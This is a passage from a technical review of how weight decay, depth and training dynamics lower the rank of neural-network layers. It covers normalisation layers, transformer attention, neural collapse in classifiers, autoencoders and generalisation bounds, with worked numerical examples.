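Residual networks can compress their features. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, report that most layers of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 fell to almost zero effective rank. But their finding concerns the effect of making networks larger, and they attribute the decrease in a complexity measure built from these ranks to SGD with momentum, not to the weight penalty.

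### Normalisation layers

A normalisation layer brings its inputs to a standard size, for example by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If a weight matrix W feeds directly into such a layer, dividing W and its biases by 10 leaves the function unchanged and divides their penalty by 100. Repeating this brings the penalty as close to zero as we like. W therefore adds nothing to the representation cost, whatever its rank.

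The same problem undermines Boix-Adsera's argument if the network normalises the signal before each block and before the unembedding. In his networks, small embeddings add little to the weight penalty but force the blocks to amplify the signal, and this amplification is why each dimension adds to the penalty. A final normalisation layer amplifies the signal without adding to the penalty. With ReLU blocks, one can then shrink the embedding and all the block weights together without changing the output, so only the unembedding matrix still contributes a definite amount.

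Weight decay still affects normalised networks, but by a different route. If only the direction of W matters, the gradient is perpendicular to W, and its size is proportional to 1/‖W‖. A step of size η then turns W through an angle proportional to η/‖W‖², so halving the weights makes each step turn them four times as far. In plain SGD, each step lengthens W slightly because the gradient is perpendicular to it, while decay shortens it. The two balance when the angle per step is about

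2√(ηλ) radians,

with λ the ordinary penalty strength. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005 this is 0.014 radians, or 0.8 degrees. The penalty sets how fast the weights turn and has no preference among the functions they compute.

For such matrices, weight decay can affect rank only through the training dynamics, as in the training account. Galanti and colleagues' bound on rank still applies, because it requires only that the norm of the matrix converge.

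### Weight decay and rank in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, combine skip connections and normalisation with attention layers. A transformer represents each piece of text, or token, as a list of numbers, and attention moves information between tokens. A query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K determine how strongly one token attends to another. A value matrix W_V and a projection matrix P determine what information passes between them. Each pair of matrices affects the output only through its product, W_KᵀW_Q or PW_V, with no nonlinearity between the factors.

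Each product is thus a linear network of depth 2, and the weight penalty on its factors acts as a nuclear norm penalty on the product. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, proved that this holds for any differentiable loss, whatever the rest of the network. They showed that the local minima under the two penalties correspond if the product's rank is limited to what its factors allow, and that this correspondence appears long before training converges.

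The early effect occurs because the penalty balances the two factors of the product. For a product ABᵀ with a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared entries of A and B, the penalty equals λ times the nuclear norm of ABᵀ if AᵀA = BᵀB. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the data loss changes AᵀA and BᵀB by the same amount, so only the penalty changes their difference, which shrinks like e^{−2λt} over time t.

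Kobayashi and colleagues trained a language model with 125 million parameters and an image transformer, changing weight decay only in the attention layers. They measured rank as the fraction of singular values needed to make up 95% of their sum. In both models, stronger decay lowered the rank of the query-key product and the value-projection product, and a decay of 0.1, a common default, lowered it noticeably compared with none. In Llama 2, a released model with 7 billion parameters, the query weights were nearly balanced with the key weights, and the value weights with the projection weights, as the theorem predicts. This balance is consistent with a penalty on rank but does not show how much rank the model lost.

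A larger study found a weaker effect at the default weight decay. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained language models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of decay. In OLMo-2 models with 1 billion parameters, the rank fell steadily as decay increased, but at the default of 0.1 the attention matrices stayed close to full rank. At 1.0, the rank of the query-key product was about half as high, while the value-projection product was still nearly full rank. In Llama-2 models, the rank of the value-projection product hardly changed up to a decay of 1.0, then collapsed, and performance dropped sharply at the same point.

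Han and colleagues note the disagreement with the earlier results but do not resolve it. Short training does not seem to explain it, since the fully trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model is also nearly full rank. The theorem treats the two products alike, so it does not predict that they would react so differently.

These experiments support the norm account for pairs of matrices inside an attention layer. They do not test whether deeper networks prefer functions of lower bottleneck rank, because they vary weight decay, and the theorem gives the depth-2 penalty however many layers the transformer has. No theorem on bottleneck rank covers a network that combines attention, skip connections and normalisation. The definition of bottleneck rank for transformers is also unsettled, since a transformer could keep few dimensions per token while storing different information in each of a thousand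 tokens. The optimiser is another gap between theory and experiment. Both studies used AdamW, and Kobayashi and colleagues showed that its resting points match those of a sum-of-squares penalty of a different strength, but only under simplifying assumptions.

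## Whether low rank helps classifiers and generalisation

A penalty that lowers a network's rank is useful only if the low-rank network predicts better. Classifiers are a good place to check this, because researchers have measured their last layers many times and usually found the same arrangement. Deep networks can often fit the same data with smaller weights and a lower rank than in this arrangement, so we can compare the two solutions.

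### Neural collapse

A classifier for K classes computes K scores and predicts the class with the highest one. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho kept training image classifiers after the networks had classified every training example correctly, and studied the features that enter the last weight matrix. They found four changes that happened together, a pattern known as neural collapse. Examples of the same class ended up with almost identical features. The K class averages spread out around their common centre until every pair was separated by the same angle, the largest possible. The last layer's weights for each class lined up with that class's average. The network came to predict the class whose average was nearest to the example's features.

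With three classes the averages form an equilateral triangle, and with four a regular tetrahedron. The averages of K classes span K − 1 dimensions, so those of 10 classes span 9, with an angle of about 96 degrees between any two averages. With squared error and no biases, the averages are instead at right angles and span K dimensions. A collapsed layer with hundreds of neurons therefore already has low rank compared with its width. The dispute is about whether the rank should fall below K − 1.

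### Treating the features as free

Most theory of neural collapse uses the free-feature model, also called the unconstrained features model. It assumes that the earlier layers can give each training example any features, and so replaces those layers with a feature matrix H that training adjusts directly. The scores are Z = W_L ⋯ W_1 H, with or without ReLUs between the matrices. Any penalty applies to H as well as to the weights. With a single weight matrix, collapse is the best solution, and every other critical point is a saddle.

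Without ReLUs, Z is a product of L + 1 matrices, so the formula for linear networks, with L + 1 in place of L, gives the smallest possible sum of their squared entries.

The model has two weaknesses. It ignores the inputs, although some features are harder to compute from the inputs than others. It also penalises the features, whereas ordinary weight decay penalises the weights of the layers that compute them.

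### Arrangements that need smaller weights

Suppose there are 10 classes with one example each, and the correct class must score at least 1 higher than every other class. We can calculate the smallest weights for three arrangements.

Under collapse, Z has nine singular values of 1, so the sum of squares per matrix is 9 at every depth. The second arrangement groups the classes into five pairs. Each pair has its own axis, with one class at each end, so the correct score is 1, the partner's score is −1 and the other scores are 0. Z then has five singular values of 2. The third arrangement places the classes at the corners of a regular decagon in a plane. Neighbouring classes are only 36 degrees apart, so a lead of 1 requires two singular values of 26.2.

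| Weight matrices after the features | Collapse (rank 9) | Five pairs (rank 5) | Decagon (rank 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 52.4 |
| 2 | 9 | 7.9 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 9 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 5.7 | 3.6 |

For an even number of classes K, the pairs need (K/2) · 2^{2/(L+1)} per matrix and collapse needs K − 1. The pairs therefore need less than collapse with two weight matrices (L = 2) and at least 6 classes, or with three or more matrices and at least 4 classes. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* proves the same thresholds for odd K. In these cases collapse is not the best solution, although it remains a local optimum.

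The theorem concerns training without a weight penalty, where cross-entropy already steers the weights towards solutions of this small-norm problem. It therefore supports a broad version of the norm account, in which the preference for small weights need not come from weight decay. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, had proved the same thresholds for cross-entropy with a weight penalty.

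As the depth grows, the best rank falls to 2, because points on a circle are enough to give every class its own highest score. Garrod and Keating proved that if λ shrinks faster than 1/L, the best Z has at most two non-negligible singular values. If λ shrinks more slowly than 1/L, or stays fixed, the best output tends to zero, as it does in linear networks with the summed penalty. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* shows that without a penalty the best arrangement in the limit is the regular polygon, at least among arrangements whose score matrix is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues and whose features are identical within each class and equal in length.

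### A low-rank solution for ReLU layers

With ReLUs and squared error, the scores must match K independent targets, so the output has rank K. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, showed that the hidden layers can still use fewer than K dimensions.

A network can fit 10 classes with middle-layer features of rank 5. Five points form ten pairs, and each class is assigned a different pair. The middle layers have one group of neurons for each point, and a class activates the two groups in its pair. These features are never negative, so the ReLU doesn't change them. The last ReLU raises the rank to 10. Each neuron before it sums the activations with weight −1 for two chosen points and +1 for the other three. The sum is positive only for classes whose pair contains neither chosen point, and the ReLU sets the rest to zero. The ten possible neurons of this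 kind have linearly independent outputs, so the last weight matrix can produce the targets. Since n points form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, 45 classes need only ten dimensions.

When the penalty applies to every weight matrix, this solution has a lower loss than collapse if there are at least four matrices and at least 6 classes, or three matrices and at least 10 classes. With four matrices, the proved ratio between the losses shrinks like K^{−1/10}, where K is the number of classes, so it halves only when K grows about a thousandfold. In every best solution, examples of the same class still have identical features in the last hidden layer, which is the first property of collapse.

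Gradient descent often found such solutions. In the free-feature model with four matrices and 10 classes, the middle layers had ranks between 5 and 8. Súkeník and colleagues then trained a ResNet-20, a small residual image classifier, with a head of several fully connected layers. When they penalised only the head and the features entering it, the ranks on CIFAR-10 were 5 or 6. With an ordinary penalty on all weights and a five-layer head, the third layer had rank 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 7 on MNIST's handwritten digits. These last runs used strong penalties, 0.08 and 0.04. With weaker penalties, the rank on CIFAR-10 stayed at 10.

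### Larger scores, poorer separation

Low-rank matrices have an advantage because they lose less size when multiplied together. Here size means the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Take K = 10 classes, L = 4 and five matrices whose squared entries each sum to 1. Under collapse, each matrix has nine singular values of 1/3, so their product has nine singular values of (1/3)^5 and a size of 1/81. At rank 2, each matrix has two singular values of 1/√2, and the product has a size of 1/4. The output under collapse is about one twentieth of the size at rank 2. For general rank r, this ratio is ((K − 1)/r)^{−L/2}, which shrinks exponentially with depth when r < K − 1.

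The lead of the correct scores also depends on how far apart the classes are. The decagon's classes are so close together that, at equal output size, its lead would be about one twelfth that of collapse. At L = 4 the decagon's output is twenty times as large, which outweighs this loss and makes its lead 1.6 times that of collapse. At L = 3 its output is less than ten times as large, and collapse has the larger lead. Not every low-rank arrangement beats collapse at a given depth, and in the earlier example with 16 classes the low-rank solution had the smaller margin.

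Cross-entropy turns scores into probabilities, and scaling up all the scores by the same factor raises the network's confidence without changing its predictions. According to *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, the low-rank solutions lower the training loss by scaling up the scores in this way. They separate the classes less well than collapsed networks, so they may overfit more.

### Why collapse still appears

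If collapse is not the best solution, something else must explain why it appears so often. Garrod and Keating proved that for small λ there are collapsed solutions from which the loss does not curve downwards in any direction, so gradient descent can settle there. They also found that in wide networks, the set of weight settings that give collapsed solutions has up to (K − 1)/r times as many dimensions as the set that gives solutions of rank r, where K is the number of classes. For 10 classes and rank 2, this factor is 4.5. Training may be more likely to reach the larger set, but they present this only as a heuristic.

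Width also changes how training begins. At first all the scores are close to zero, and cross-entropy raises each correct score and lowers all the others equally, which is exactly the direction of collapse. Very wide random matrices hardly distort this push, because they stretch all the relevant directions by nearly the same amount. The singular values of Z therefore start almost equal. (The random networks in which Huh and colleagues found low rank had only 32 neurons per layer.)

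Narrower networks start with larger differences, and depth amplifies them, because larger singular values grow faster, as in the linear networks trained from small weights. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* analyses a special starting point for which the equations simplify. There, collapse is unstable until the sum of the singular values, in suitable units, exceeds

(K − 1)(L − 1)/(L + 1).

This threshold is zero at L = 1, (K − 1)/3 at L = 2 and (K − 1)/2 at L = 3. Training reaches collapse only if the singular values are still close to equal when the scores pass the threshold, so the set of starting points that lead to collapse (its basin of attraction) shrinks with depth.

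Súkeník and colleagues found that wide free-feature models were much more likely to collapse than narrow ones, and so ended with a higher loss. Weak penalties and small step sizes also made collapse more likely. In ResNet-20 networks with ReLU heads, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, *The Implicit Bias of Depth* reports that the effective rank of the scores fell as the head became deeper and generally rose as it became wider. These results favour the training account, because the width and the starting point determine which of several local optima the network reaches.

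### Networks that provably collapse

Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, studied a whole network trained by gradient descent instead of treating the features as free variables. The network ends in at least two linear layers, and the loss is the squared error on targets that are 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere.

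The penalty gradually balances the linear layers, so the last weight matrix responds to every direction in which its input features vary. If two examples of a class had different features, their outputs would differ. Since a good fit gives them the same output, their features must be nearly equal.

For the class averages to spread out symmetrically, the ratio between how much the linear part as a whole stretches its strongest and weakest directions must also stay bounded as linear layers are added. If that ratio is 100, the ratio for the last matrix is only 100^{1/5}, or 2.5, with five balanced linear layers, and 1.26 with twenty. The class averages therefore approach right angles as the number of linear layers grows. Jacot and colleagues proved such bounds for networks near the global minimum, and a similar bound for at least one of the linear layers in networks that fit the data and are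 stable at a large step size.

This is consistent with the low-rank solutions of 2024. Ten independent targets force every linear layer at the end of the network to have rank at least 10, but those solutions rely on a ReLU just before the last matrix. The rank bound doesn't apply to cross-entropy, because two dimensions are enough for the correct score to be highest.

The assumptions are also restrictive. The first layer needs at least as many neurons as there are training examples, no later hidden layer may be wider than the one before it, and the activation is a smoothed, leaky version of the ReLU. λ and the step size must be small, and a suitable starting point has a small second weight matrix and large weights elsewhere.

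Skip connections give a more general reason for collapse. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, studied networks with normalisation layers and one weight matrix per block. As we saw for residual networks, the penalty for moving features gradually through L such blocks shrinks like 1/L, so a deep network can move each training example to any position with almost no penalty. Normalisation fixes the length of the features, so only the last weight matrix has a penalty that doesn't vanish as L grows. The problem then reduces to the free-feature model with a single matrix, where collapse is optimal. The distance between the best network and exact collapse is at most of order L^{−1/2}, apart from logarithmic factors.

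With two matrices per block, the penalty for moving the features does not vanish, so the proof requires the penalty strength on the blocks to shrink faster than 1/log L while the strength on the last matrix stays fixed. Súkeník and colleagues give a dataset on which collapse fails without such a condition, and leave open what the best network looks like when the penalty is constant. The result for transformers also requires each context to have a single correct label, which rules out usual language model training, where the same words can continue in many ways.

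They trained ResNets and transformers with 2 to 34 blocks and found stronger collapse in deeper networks. Depth thus has opposite effects in the two designs, lowering the rank below K − 1 in a plain head and strengthening collapse in residual blocks. Most of the networks in which Papyan, Han and Donoho observed collapse had skip connections, and VGG, which has none, collapsed least.

### Test accuracy

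*The Implicit Bias of Depth* also reports that, among 45 networks trained on MNIST, those with a lower effective rank tended to have poorer test accuracy. This agrees with the warning about confidence, but the networks differed in the depth and width of their heads, either of which could have affected accuracy directly. A high effective rank doesn't guarantee good accuracy either, since networks with random weights can have one and still predict badly. A cleaner comparison would train one architecture from different starting points until some copies collapse and others reach the low-rank solutions.

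The direct evidence is that a rank below K − 1 harms classifiers, but this evidence comes from one easy dataset. The best arguments for low rank come from other tasks.

### Denoising autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network trained to return its own input. The identity function does this perfectly, but it also returns any noise unchanged. Jacot proved that if the data lie on a k-dimensional surface and the network has learned a function of rank k, the network removes noise close to the data.

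Near a typical data point the surface is flat, and the network acts as a single linear piece. It must return every nearby point on the surface unchanged, which already uses all k dimensions of its output. It must therefore map any nearby input off the surface onto the surface.

The proof shows that the output lies on the surface, but not that it is the point nearest the input. If the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, the function (x, y) ↦ (x + cy, 0) has rank 1 and returns all the data unchanged for any c. A large c turns a little vertical noise into a large horizontal error. The function's only nonzero singular value is √(1 + c²), so among these functions the penalty favours c = 0, which gives the nearest point.

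Jacot trained autoencoders with a weight penalty of λ = 0.0001 on MNIST and on points along a curve in the plane. The deep networks cleaned up noisy digits and moved random points onto the curve, while a shallow network did not. He shows example outputs but does not report test error. The argument also depends on the network finding the right rank, because an autoencoder whose rank is too low merges inputs that should stay distinct.

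### Boundaries between classes

A classifier of bottleneck rank 1 maps each input to a single number, and its classes occupy intervals on a line. A point where two intervals meet borders only two classes, so the input space has no triple points (points where three or more classes meet).

Jacot tested this on four classes shaped like identical inverted S-curves, placed side by side. Networks of depth 2 learned boundaries with triple points, where three classes meet, but networks of depth 9 did not. Adding or removing the weight penalty made little difference, as expected with cross-entropy.

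The deeper network's boundaries suit this task because the four classes lie in a row. If three classes filled three equal sectors of a disc, their true regions would meet at the centre, and a rank-1 classifier would have to separate two of them with a strip of the third. The experiment confirms that depth changes the shape of the boundaries, but whether this reduces errors depends on how the classes are arranged.

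### How many examples a low-rank network needs

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the gap between a network's average loss on new data and on its training data. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, proved one that improves when the weight matrices have low rank. For a network of width W and depth L whose matrices have rank r, the number of examples needed grows as

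W · r · L²,

apart from constants and logarithms. Counting parameters without using the rank gives about W² · L². At width 1,000, depth 10 and rank 10, the first expression is 1 million and the second is 100 million. Older bounds based on the sum of squares of each matrix are worse still. If every matrix has r equal singular values of 1, they require a number of examples that grows like r^L, or 10 billion here.

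In practice, weight matrices are only approximately low-rank, so the bound replaces the rank of each layer with a Schatten quasi-norm, whose exponent p can differ between layers. The bound then includes the product of the layers' largest singular values, raised to the power 2p/(p + 2). A smaller p reduces the effect of this product but counts small singular values more heavily. The proof assumes independent examples and a bounded loss whose rate of change with respect to the scores is also bounded.

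The bound favours low rank, but it differs little between the two solutions in dispute. Lowering the rank of the matrices from 1,000 to 9, their rank in a collapsed 10-class network, divides the estimate by about 110. Lowering it further to 2 divides the estimate by another 4.5 at most. Collapsed networks therefore already get most of the benefit, and they also separate the classes better.

The bound also does not explain measured test error. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, far fewer than the million examples in the calculation, yet networks of this size learn it well. Because the bound is only an upper limit, it cannot show that a higher-rank network would do worse.

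The bound of Li and Xu depends on the features instead of the weight matrices. For fully connected networks, the gap is at most of the order of

√( (1/n) · sum over layers of (width in + width out) · (effective dimension of the features) ),

where n is the number of examples and the effective dimension is a smoothed version of the rank. With the same width, depth and rank as before, the sum is about 200,000. This is the kind of complexity that fell as their networks grew, so the bound could help explain why large networks generalise. But their unconditional theorem measures the features partly on the unknown distribution of new data. To compute the bound from the training set alone they need a further condition, and they have not shown that trained networks satisfy it.

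### Changing one training example

A learning method is stable if replacing one training example barely changes its predictions, and stable methods have similar errors on training data and new data. In *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026) asked when the smallest-weight ReLU network that fits the data exactly is stable. They considered networks with one output and no biases, trained on labels of −1 and 1.

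Suppose the first few layers are already stable and the next weight matrix has almost rank 1. That matrix passes on little more than one number, whose sign determines the sign of the output. The smallest-weight solution keeps this number away from zero, since otherwise the later layers would need large weights to turn it into ±1. A small change in the early layers therefore cannot flip the prediction. El Harzli and colleagues constructed a counterexample in which the early layers are stable but no low-rank layer follows. In that case, replacing one training example changes the output by an amount that does not shrink as the training set grows.

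This is the most direct argument that low rank itself can protect a network's predictions, but it depends heavily on two assumptions. The theorem assumes that the early layers are stable, and that some network whose weight matrices each have norm at most B can generate the labels, however many examples there are.

The constants in the theorem's bound are very large. If changing one example alters the early layers by at most ε, the bound for the whole network is at least of order B^{2L−k+1} · ε, where k is the position of the low-rank layer. With B = 2, ten layers and an exactly rank-1 second layer, the factor is about 524,000. If ε falls as one over the square root of the number of examples, cancelling this factor takes about 275 billion examples, so the theorem cannot explain the test error of any network trained on ordinary data. The theorem also covers only two classes and a single output,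 where rank 1 is enough and the network cannot lose a dimension it needs.
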